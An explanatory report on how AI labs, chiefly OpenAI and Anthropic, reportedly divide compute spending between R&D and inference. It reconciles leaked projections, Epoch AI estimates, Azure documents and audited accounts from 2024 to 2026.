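# How OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs reportedly divide compute spending between training and inference

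## What a split between training and inference counts

AI labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, spend billions of dollars a year on compute, meaning time on specialised chips in large data centres. Some of that money pays for training, in which a lab builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of data. Some pays for inference, which is running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The split affects how fast a lab's research can go and whether it can turn a profit. Few labs publish it, and most of the figures come from leaked documents and unnamed sources and do not all cover the same things.

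The split is hard to measure partly because a lab moves the same pool of chips, rented or owned, between uses. A chip can answer customers in the afternoon and run an experiment overnight. The lab also commits to paying for the whole pool long before it knows how it will use it. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which leaves its near-term costs largely fixed, and compares the company to an airline that pays for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats fill. Someone then has to decide how much of the bill to assign to serving customers and how much to research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, says that companies rarely disclose the result. Anthropic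 did disclose a split in October 2026, in its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the part of that split that served customers is an estimate.

### The terms and the accounts

Inference compute is the computing power a lab uses to run finished models for users, paying or not. R&D compute is all the computing power it uses to develop models: experiments at various sizes, synthetic data generation (model-written training material), failed runs, unreleased models, and the final training runs that produce the released versions. People often use "training" to mean only the final runs, which Epoch AI has found to be a minority of R&D compute spending. The inference share is inference compute spending divided by the sum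 of inference and R&D compute spending.

Company accounts seldom list training or inference separately. They usually sort costs by business purpose, so outsiders have to estimate the split from those categories. Cost of revenue covers the direct costs of serving customers, including inference for paying users. Research and development includes R&D compute. Sales and marketing is mostly advertising and sales staff, though at some companies it also includes a good deal of inference.

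None of these lines holds compute alone. Researchers' salaries and share awards sit beside the chips under research and development. Cost of revenue can include payments that buy no computing at all: OpenAI has reportedly handed about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, its investor and cloud provider, and Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, point out that ordinary accounting would put such a payment in cost of revenue. (They leave it out of their own margin, on the ground that it divides the profits between two companies and is not really a cost of running models.)

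A bill from a cloud provider is easier to interpret, since a cloud provider mostly sells compute. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.047 billion under cost of revenue, according to documents quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. The newsletter says the larger sum was most likely the cost of training models. That seems fair, but the figures cover only one supplier, and "training" here has to mean R&D compute broadly. Anthropic's filing instead has an expense line for "compute and infrastructure", which came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That line covers both training and inference, so it doesn't show the split between them.

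Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, which normally leaves out the cost of training models. Compute margin, which OpenAI uses internally, is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. A lab can have high margins on both measures and still lose a great deal of money, because neither counts R&D compute.

### One lab, four answers

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on compute in a year: $1 billion on final training runs, $4 billion on experiments, $1 billion on generating training data, $2.5 billion on serving paying users and $1.5 billion on serving free users. If inference means serving users, whether paying or free, its share is 40%. Other reasonable ways of counting give very different shares.

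| What counts as inference | Out of what total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serving all users ($4 billion) | All compute ($10 billion) | 40% |
| Serving paying users only ($2.5 billion) | All compute ($10 billion) | 25% |
| Serving all users and generating training data ($5 billion) | All compute ($10 billion) | 50% |
| Serving all users ($4 billion) | Serving plus final training runs ($5 billion) | 80% |

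Every row describes the same lab. A reader might think it had largely finished its research after seeing only the 80% figure, or that it was mainly a research institute with a small commercial business after seeing only the 25%.

### The choices behind the answer

Free users make the largest difference at a company like OpenAI, which has about 910 million of them, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). A company can book free-user inference under cost of revenue, as a cost of serving customers, or under sales and marketing, as a cost of finding them. Some AI startups already book part of their inference as marketing, according to the technology news site The Information. This makes their gross margins look better but doesn't change their overall losses. If the invented lab takes in $5 billion of revenue and its cost of revenue is all compute, its gross margin is 20% with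 free users in cost of revenue and 50% with free users under marketing, while its compute margin is 50% in both cases.

Outsiders have disagreed about where OpenAI records the cost of inference for free users. Sevilla and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, against an earlier report of only $300 million for all of 2024. They explained the difference by saying that the 2025 figure included inference for free users and the 2024 figure did not. PitchBook instead treats this cost, which it puts at about $2.9 billion, as already counted in OpenAI's 33% gross margin. Unless OpenAI divides the cost between two lines, only one of these readings can be right, and an analyst who uses the wrong one will either count the cost twice or leave it out.

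Training a model can also involve running one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is technically inference and can take up much of the work, which is why Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy". Generating synthetic data also requires running a model. All of this would count as inference if jobs were sorted by what the chips are doing, but the definition of inference compute treats it as research because it doesn't serve customers. For the invented lab, sorting by what the chips are doing gives an inference share of 50% when data generation is counted as inference, and 55% if half the money for final training runs also went on producing attempts.

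The split also depends on when costs are recorded. Until recently Anthropic mostly bought computing services from cloud providers and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly describe how it is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and amortising the costs, which means spreading them over several years of accounts instead of recording them when the money is paid. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also plans to set up its own data centres. Mixing the two treatments can badly distort the split. Suppose the invented lab spent its $4 billion for serving users on equipment that it will use for five years, and rented everything else. Its first-year accounts would include $0.8 billion of inference and $6 billion of R&D compute, an inference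 share of 12%, although 40% of the money spent that year went on inference.

Cloud credits, which a lab can spend only on a provider's computing services, can also distort the split. Sevilla and colleagues note that Microsoft put both money and compute into OpenAI, and compute received as an investment may not appear as cash spending. If $3 billion of the invented lab's experiments ran on credits, someone adding up cash payments would count $4 billion of inference in a total of $7 billion, or 57%.

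Some inference costs never appear on the lab's books. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and owed OpenAI 20% of that revenue until the two companies revised their deal, The Information reports. When Microsoft runs the models for those customers on its own chips, it pays the cost. That cost belongs in a count of what the world spends on running OpenAI's models, but not in a count of what OpenAI spends. If a partner spent $3 billion a year serving the invented lab's models, including that spending would raise the inference share from 40% to 54%.

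Anthropic's sales through partners raise a different problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their own cloud customers, and Strauss and O'Reilly say those sales bring in over two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic books the full amount billed for these sales as revenue and records the partners' portion under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The line that may include free-user inference at OpenAI therefore contains something like a sales commission at Anthropic, so a rule of thumb that works for one company's accounts will fail on the other's. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each partner or earns through each.

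### Money, chips and operations

All of these are shares of money. Shares of chips, or of the arithmetic that the chips perform, can come out quite differently. Denain and Wu convert between money and arithmetic with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main stages of training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Experiments also tend to waste chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, while labs take care to keep the hardware busy during a final run. If the invented lab's final runs reach 30% utilisation and everything else reaches 10%, on the same chips at the same price, final runs account for 10% of the spending but 25% of the operations. Inference accounts for 40% of the spending but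 33% of the operations.

Prices also make a lab's split of spending differ from its split of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, so each dollar bought fewer chip-hours than it would have under those contracts. Even a split of chips depends on how idle time is counted. If users need 60 of a lab's 100 chips at the busiest hour but only 30 on average, and research uses the chips that users don't need, then inference takes 30% of the chip-hours, but the lab still needs at least 60 chips to serve its users.

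The useful output of the chips is a separate quantity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A lab could therefore do far more inference work from one year to the next without giving inference a larger share of its resources.

### What rests on the number

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend partly on how much compute goes into research, which a forecaster who knows only a lab's total compute has to guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking compute allocation, how much of AI research AI itself performs, and how well the actions of AI agents are overseen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, for one week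 in July 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6%. Converting these shares into chips or dollars requires knowing Anthropic's total R&D compute.

The split also matters to the argument over profits. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each model earns back its development cost and that the losses come from building the next one. Sevilla and colleagues tested this claim on GPT-5. They estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during the model's four months as its flagship, after covering inference for both free and paying users, and that it had spent about $5 billion on R&D, including staff, in the four months before the release. On those estimates, GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost. But they acknowledge that there is no clean way to assign research to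 individual models, and a narrower count of GPT-5's development costs would have brought the result closer to what Altman and Amodei suggested.

Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute have the same definition problem. Denain and Wu observe that people discussing such thresholds often mean the final training run, although developing the model costs far more. They add that a competitor who learns from a leading lab which ideas work could skip much of the experimenting and reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. At the invented lab, a rule about final training runs would cover $1 billion of the $6 billion spent on developing models.

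## The first reported figures: OpenAI in 2024

The first detailed estimate of how OpenAI divided its spending appeared on 24 July 2024, in an analysis by Amir Efrati and Aaron Holmes for The Information. Using internal financial data and accounts from people involved in the business, they concluded that OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion that year. According to Krietzberg's *OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year*, they reported that as of March the company was on course to spend at least $4 billion in 2024 on renting the Microsoft servers that ran ChatGPT and its other models. OpenAI had planned to spend $800 million on training, including data licences, but it sped up its plans, and The Information thought the cost could reach $3 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* gives the server cost as "nearly" $4 billion, rather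 than "at least" that much, and the combined total as $7 billion. Those figures would make the inference share about 57%, or slightly more without the data licences.

The $4 billion seems to be an estimate of rent and not a figure from OpenAI's books. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage that explains it (Willison (2024) copied it out the next day): one person who knew the cluster that OpenAI rented from Microsoft put its size at the equivalent of 350,000 Nvidia A100 chips, about 290,000 of them running ChatGPT. An article in the newsletter The Batch, *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, adds that Microsoft charged about $10.30 an hour for a server with eight chips. Multiplying these together gives almost exactly the reported sum:

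350,000 chips ÷ 8 × $10.30 × 8,760 hours = $3.95 billion a year

The $4 billion figure for inference assumes that the cluster stayed the same size all year and ran only inference. The chips running ChatGPT account for about $3.3 billion of that. If the other 60,000 chips also did some research, OpenAI spent less than $4 billion on inference.

### The investor documents

In September 2024 OpenAI was raising money, and reporters soon obtained the documents it was sending to potential investors. In *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*, Isaac and Griffith (2024) reported for The New York Times that the company expected about $3.7 billion in sales that year and, by a financial professional's reading of the documents, a loss of roughly $5 billion. The documents left several large expenses unexplained, and the article gave no split between training and inference.

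*OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024), published by The Information on 9 October, described the company's financial projections. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* lists the main costs projected for 2024: about $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference, $700 million for salaries, $500 million for data and a $700 million payment to Microsoft. These add up to $6.9 billion. Revenue of about $4 billion and a loss of $5 billion imply total costs of about $9 billion, so the list leaves out roughly $2 billion.

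Some of that was probably more compute. Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* quotes a second New York Times article, from October, which reported that OpenAI expected to spend at least $5.4 billion on computing through the end of 2024. Training and inference together total only $5 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* reports that the projections for 2026 included $10 billion for training and a separate $5 billion for research. Epoch AI, which pieced the reports together in 2025, also listed research compute separately for 2024, with $1 billion amortised over "multiple years", $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference.

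All of these were forecasts for the full year, since OpenAI shared the documents before the last quarter had begun.

Between July and October the figure for training stayed at $3 billion, while the figure for inference fell by half. The July training figure included data, which the October list has separately. The October inference figure has the advantage of coming from the company. But OpenAI was promoting to investors a measure of profit that left out the cost of training, so every dollar it classified as training instead of inference made the business look better. There is no evidence that it moved costs for that reason, but it did decide for itself which costs went in each category. Later evidence has not settled the matter. A leak published by Where's Your Ed At put inference at more than $3.2 billion for April to December 2024 alone, while the audited accounts, as TechSpot reports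 them, show a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion for the whole year.

### How Epoch AI reached $7 billion

The $1 billion for research compute was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and the reports did not say how many. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. It also did not know how OpenAI distinguished research from training, so it combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute. Adding $1.8 billion for inference brings the total to $6.8 billion. Inference is 26% of that total, or 29% if calculated from the rounded figures of $2 billion and $7 billion.

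The assumed schedule changes this result less than the choice between the autumn and July figures for inference does:

| Years over which OpenAI spread the research compute | R&D compute in 2024 | Inference share if inference cost $1.8 billion | Inference share if it cost $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | $5 billion | 26% | 44% |
| 3 | $6 billion | 23% | 40% |
| 4 | $7 billion | 20% | 36% |

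R&D compute takes at least half of the money in every row, regardless of the schedule. But the table, like Epoch AI's method, treats the whole charge as 2024 purchases. If part of the $1 billion was a delayed charge for research compute bought in 2023, OpenAI spent less on research compute in 2024 than the table shows. The $3 billion for training may have a similar problem. Siegler noted in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* that the company's projected profit for 2026 seemed to depend on spreading training costs over several years, and it isn't clear which of the other projections did the same.

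OpenAI's cash burn is also a poor guide to its compute spending. The company burned only $340 million in the first half of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with an expected loss of $5 billion for the year. The Decoder suggests one reason is that Microsoft appeared to be covering part of the cloud bill with credits that counted toward its investment.

Epoch AI counted only OpenAI's own spending, not what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models for its customers through Azure and products such as Copilot. Epoch thought Microsoft's cost was probably significant but smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. If Microsoft spent at most $1.8 billion, including that would raise the inference share to no more than 42%.

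As a check, Epoch AI compared the total with revenue. A company with $3.7 billion of revenue and large losses must have spent far more than $4 billion, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50%. This test is fairly weak, because spending $1.5 billion or $2.5 billion would have left margins of 59% or 32%, neither of which would be absurd for a company growing that fast. The check does count against the July figure of $4 billion for inference, which exceeds OpenAI's revenue, but it isn't decisive, because a company that serves most of its users for free can spend more on inference than it earns.

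### What the final training runs cost

Epoch AI estimated that roughly $500 million of the $5 billion went on final training runs. To match spending in calendar 2024, it counted the cost of models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, since a lab trains a model some months before the public sees it. Aigazine attributes $400 million to GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025, and $80 million to everything else.

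For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the size of the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it multiplied chips by hours by price. It gave each input a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The number of chips came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another group's estimate; the run probably lasted from May to September. The geometric middle of each range gives about the published figure:

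63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = $390 million

The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end, though they are unlikely to all be off in the same direction.

For the other models, Epoch AI instead guessed a range for the number of training operations and converted it into money with standard assumptions about utilisation and price. For GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024, the range was 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. On a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, that costs between $19 million and $93 million. Some of the ranges are very wide (a factor of 100 for the video model Sora Turbo), but those models cost so little that the uncertainty hardly affects the total.

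Final runs therefore took 9.6% of R&D compute spending, the figure that Denain and Wu use. It seems safe to conclude that they took less than half. If GPT-4.5 had cost $1.2 billion, final runs would still have taken only about a quarter of the $5 billion. At Epoch AI's central estimate, they would reach half only if R&D compute had cost less than $1 billion. Comparing inference with final runs alone would give an inference share of 79% for OpenAI in 2024.

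It is less clear what the other $4.5 billion bought, because Epoch AI got that number by subtraction. It covers basic research, experimental runs and models that OpenAI had not released. The estimate therefore supports the claim that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went neither on serving users nor on the final runs of models released by March 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) goes further than this evidence allows. Under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", it says that most of the fleet was not used for training runs. But the $4.5 billion would include any full-scale run in autumn 2024 for a model released in summer 2025, and few people would call such a run an experiment.

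Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its compute in 2024 on training runs, 20% on generating synthetic data, 4% on research experiments and 33% on serving users. Of the $5.4 billion total that Dean took from The New York Times, that would be about $2.2 billion for training runs and $0.2 billion for experiments. This seems to be the opposite of Epoch AI's finding, but much of the disagreement may be over labels, because Dean counted attempts at a next-generation model as training runs whether or not OpenAI had released the result. The choice of labels affects estimates of how cheaply a competitor could catch up, since a competitor can skip only the experiments. Dean called this part of the forecast a best guess, and the leaked totals aren't enough to show whether Dean's or Epoch AI's breakdown is right.

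### How the figures spread

These figures have since appeared in so many places that they can look well confirmed. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a widely circulated report from the investment firm BOND, compared OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion with compute expenses of $5 billion. BOND credited The Information and public estimates, and its compute total matches the sum of the October figures for training and inference. Epoch AI also gives a figure of $5 billion, but it covers only R&D compute, so it does not confirm BOND's figure for total compute.

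PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* also presents old projections as new. It attributes to "a new report" the same figures that Weinberg published in October 2024, including the $340 million of cash burned in half a year. It compares the 2026 loss with early estimates for 2025, whereas Weinberg compared it with the loss expected for 2024.

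Epoch AI has been fairly open about how little data it has. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that covered seven companies but had only 11 records of compute spending. The label "media report" marks information available only through the press, usually from an insider or from documents a journalist has seen. Epoch AI warns users not to treat any single entry as completely reliable.

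Most of these works trace back to two newsrooms and to projections that OpenAI prepared for investors in a single funding round. Both newsrooms saw such documents, which is good evidence that the documents were real and that the reporters copied the numbers correctly. But OpenAI may have forecast its fourth quarter badly or categorized its costs poorly, and any such error would appear in every work that relied on the documents. Denain and Wu later found that final runs were also a minority at two Chinese labs, which makes the 9.6% more believable but can't be used to check the $5 billion. The July report had its own sources, and its figure for inference was twice as high. Its $3 billion for training matches the documents, but the person who supplied it may have known the company's forecast.

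Some evidence comes from outside the leaks. The satellite images are relevant only to GPT-4.5, but Altman also said publicly in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean used that remark to check the 33% for serving users and arrived at $1.8 billion, the same as the figure in Epoch AI's reconstruction. Dean assumed that output roughly tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled once OpenAI released its reasoning models, that users sent about as much text as they received, and that the chips ran at 10% utilisation. Halving the assumed utilisation would have doubled the estimate, to nearly the $4 billion that The Information reported in July.

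## OpenAI in 2025 and 2026: a conflicting leak and the audited accounts

OpenAI reportedly projected about $9 billion of R&D compute for 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI forecast total spending of roughly $22 billion, sales of $13 billion and a net loss of $9 billion in documents it shared with investors that summer.

The $2.5 billion cited as OpenAI's inference cost for the first half of 2025 was reported both as cash burn and as cost of revenue. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI had told shareholders it took in about $4.3 billion in those six months and burned $2.5 billion in cash. Where's Your Ed At, crediting The Information, gave the same sum as "cost of revenue" and took it to be the cost of inference. Both labels may be right, because the audited accounts later put cost of revenue at 57% of revenue for the whole of 2025,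 and at that rate the cost of revenue on $4.3 billion would be about $2.5 billion.

### The Azure documents

In November 2025 Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, published much higher figures. They came from documents about OpenAI's inference spending on Microsoft's Azure cloud and its revenue-share payments to Microsoft.

| Quarter | Inference at Azure | Revenue share paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
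| Q1 2024 | $547 million | $77 million |
| Q2 2024 | $748 million | $110 million |
| Q3 2024 | $1,005 million | $139 million |
| Q4 2024 | $1,467 million | $168 million |
| Q1 2025 | $2,075 million | $206 million |
| Q2 2025 | $2,947 million | $248 million |
| Q3 2025 | $3,648 million | $411 million |

That makes $3.77 billion of inference in 2024, $5.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months. The half-year figure is twice the cost of revenue that The Information had reportedly found for the same period, and covers only one supplier. Late bills can't explain the difference, because the documents list each cost in the quarter it was incurred, regardless of when OpenAI paid it.

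Zitron had no figure for training, so the documents alone aren't enough to calculate inference's share of compute spending. Before publishing, he discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter, and Microsoft and OpenAI both declined to comment to the newspaper. It is somewhat reassuring that a second newsroom saw the numbers and asked the companies about them, but that falls well short of confirming them.

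The revenue-share column is a reason to be cautious about the inference column. If Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, the payments imply revenue of at least $2.47 billion in 2024 and $2.27 billion in the first half of 2025. OpenAI actually had $3.7 billion in 2024 and reported $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025. Zitron called the implied figures minimums and noted that they might leave out money Microsoft paid OpenAI from its own sales of OpenAI's models. Zitron also could not see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion in revenue in 2025, but it did. Either the payments left something out or the 20% did not apply to all of OpenAI's revenue, and the inference column may also omit some spending or include extra items.

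The Azure figures also fit poorly with OpenAI's compute margin, which The Information put at 70% in October 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's revenue averaged close to $1.5 billion a month between August and December. At a 70% margin, serving paying users would have cost about $450 million a month, but the Azure documents show average inference spending of $1.2 billion a month in the quarter that ended in September. Both figures could be right if free users and other unpaid uses took more than 60% of the inference. That is possible because OpenAI has so many free users (TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports only about 50 million subscribers), but Sevilla and colleagues calculated from The Information's reporting that free users took only 40–50%.

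### The audited accounts

In June 2026, Zitron (2026) published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. This time the Financial Times independently verified the documents. It reported that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to Stan's (2026) summary in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

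| | 2024 | 2025 | Charged by Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
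| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | |

These are the best figures for OpenAI so far, because an outside auditor checked the accounts and a second newsroom checked the documents. But OpenAI decided how to divide its computing bills among expense lines, and the research line still includes staff costs.

The audited accounts show that the summer forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on sales but $12 billion too low on spending. Staff shares may explain half of the gap, since OpenAI awarded $6 billion of them in 2025 and a forecast for investors could easily have left them out. Even so, research spending was larger than outsiders had thought. Research charges from Microsoft alone exceeded the $9 billion projected for all R&D compute, and Sevilla and colleagues had estimated $15 billion for R&D including staff, about $4 billion below the audited figure.

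The audited figures imply a gross margin of 43% in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. The Information had reported 33% for 2025. Sevilla and colleagues interpret that 33% as the margin after subtracting all inference costs, including those for free users, which would put inference spending at about $8.8 billion. If they are right, the audited cost of revenue excludes at least $1.3 billion of inference spending.

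The gap is probably wider than that, because cost of revenue is likely to include Microsoft's share of revenue. Subtracting 20% of revenue from the 2025 cost of revenue leaves $4.9 billion, close to the $4.5 billion The Information reported for serving paying users. Doing the same for 2024 leaves $1.9 billion, close to the $2 billion in that year's investor documents. These near matches suggest that cost of revenue is mostly inference for paying users plus the revenue share, although the payments in the Azure documents were well below 20% of revenue.

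### Whether free users explain the gap

On this reading, OpenAI counts the cost of inference for free users as marketing. In March 2026, after getting new information and hearing from people familiar with the matter, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate for inference and removed the cost of serving free users from their estimate for marketing. They put that cost at around $4 billion for 2025.

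The company-wide totals then fit together fairly well. The $5.73 billion for marketing could include $4 billion of inference, leaving $1.7 billion for advertising and sales staff. Adding the $4 billion to the $4.9 billion for paying users gives $8.9 billion, which is consistent with the 33% margin.

It does not explain the Azure documents, though. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* (2026) calculates that Microsoft received 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55% of its research and development spending, but only 9% of its sales and marketing spending. Free-user inference at Azure that OpenAI booked as marketing can therefore have cost at most $527 million. Microsoft charged OpenAI $6.6 billion outside research for the full year, whereas inference spending in the Azure documents had already reached $8.67 billion by the end of September. If fourth-quarter spending only matched the third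 quarter's, the year's total would be $12.3 billion, nearly twice the maximum implied by the accounts.

The small marketing charge also fits poorly with the company-wide reading. If OpenAI booked $4 billion of free-user inference as marketing, at least $3.5 billion of it must have gone to suppliers other than Microsoft, even though Microsoft received most of the cost of revenue. OpenAI may have served free users largely from other clouds, or it may have charged some of their inference to a different line of its accounts.

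Several other explanations for the Azure gap are possible:

- **Revenue share.** If the inference column somehow included these payments, removing them would lower the nine-month figure only to $7.8 billion. If they sit in the audited cost of revenue, there is even less room there for inference, and the gap grows.
- **Credits.** The accounts record expenses, which normally include computing bought with Microsoft's credits, so credits help only if OpenAI treated them as a price cut.
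- **List prices.** The documents may value computing at Azure's standard prices while OpenAI paid less. Bringing $12.3 billion down to $6.6 billion would take a discount of 46%, or about two-thirds if $2.6 billion of Microsoft's charges were revenue share. A customer of this size might get such terms, but Zitron presented the figures as what OpenAI spent.
- **Research jobs.** Azure may count any job that runs a model as inference, including reinforcement learning attempts, synthetic data generation and use by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI would book much of that under research and development.

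The last explanation seems most likely because it fits both sets of documents. It would mean that $2 billion to $6 billion, and perhaps more, of the Azure "inference" spending was for R&D compute. No published document confirms this, and a discount could also account for part of the difference.

In the 2024 accounts, cost of revenue and sales and marketing add up to $3.76 billion, which matches the Azure figure for that year almost exactly, but almost certainly by coincidence. If the Azure figure made up that whole total, no money would be left for the revenue share, advertising or salespeople.

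### The range for 2025

The accounts and the leak give different inference shares depending on which figures go into the calculation.

| Figure used for inference | Figure used for R&D compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Audited cost of revenue, $7.5 billion | Research charges from Microsoft, $10.59 billion | 41% |
| Azure inference for nine months, $8.67 billion | Three-quarters of those charges, $7.94 billion | 52% |
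| Microsoft's charges outside research, $6.6 billion | Research charges from Microsoft, $10.59 billion | 38% |
| Reported inference for all users, $8.5 billion | Audited research and development less estimated staff costs, $14.7 billion | 37% |

The 41% estimate of inference's share uses cost of revenue from all suppliers but R&D compute from only one. Leaving out R&D compute from other clouds makes the estimate too high, as does counting any revenue-share payments or customer support included in cost of revenue. The estimate also omits free-user inference booked outside cost of revenue, which makes it too low. These errors partly cancel, so the estimate may be close to the truth even though the method is flawed.

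The 52% is useful because both figures concern Microsoft, but it probably counts some computing twice. Microsoft's charges outside research are too small to cover all the Azure inference, so if OpenAI paid the prices in the Azure documents, some of that inference must also be among the research charges. If this overlapping inference served users and OpenAI booked it as research, inference took about 67% of everything OpenAI spent with Microsoft. If it was research work that involved running models, the share falls to about 38%, as in the third row. The calculation also assumes that research spending was even through the year. If it rose, three-quarters of the annual charge is too much for the first nine months, and the 52% is slightly too low.

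The fourth row relies on more assumptions but covers all suppliers. Its inference figure combines the $4.5 billion for paying users with about $4 billion for free users. For staff, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 60% of the $6 billion in share awards went to people doing R&D, and their figures for salaries and benefits add about $0.9 billion. Subtracting these staff costs, about $4.5 billion in total, from the audited research line leaves $14.7 billion. Some of that paid for data and other things besides compute, so inference's true share is probably higher than 37%. If R&D compute had cost only the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged, the share would be 45%.

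About 40% is therefore a reasonable estimate of inference's share in 2025, with a plausible range from the high 30s to the mid 40s. Sevilla and colleagues also used 40% when dividing staff costs, but they drew on much of the same reporting, so their figure is hardly independent support. The strongest case that most of the spending went to inference rests on the Azure documents, and it holds only if OpenAI booked billions of dollars of ordinary inference for customers as research.

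Spending on inference probably grew a little faster than spending on research during the year. Cost of revenue rose to 2.8 times its 2024 level, while research and development expenses rose to 2.5 times theirs. Marketing expenses, which may include inference for free users, rose more than fivefold.

### Spending, commitments and cash in 2026

In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in the court case between the company and Elon Musk. According to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), Brockman expected OpenAI to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, compared with roughly $30 million in 2017. That would be more than double the $19–23 billion that the estimates above give for 2025.

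OpenAI's larger spending figures cover several years and mostly concern computing it has not used yet. In February the company gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a private presentation in July had a figure 43% higher. Some of the increase may come from a change of definition, because the February figure was for compute and the July figure was for computing power and infrastructure. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, reports that computing agreements through 2030 are expected to cost about $750 billion. None of these totals can be used to calculate inference's share of compute spending in 2026.

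Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its long-range compute total rose. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so OpenAI can use more computing without paying for all of it up front.

In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending had accelerated in the second half and that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The February forecast for 2026 had been $25 billion, and OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to 杨, who attributes the outflow mainly to computing agreements and hardware development. The hardware includes a custom chip and a consumer device.

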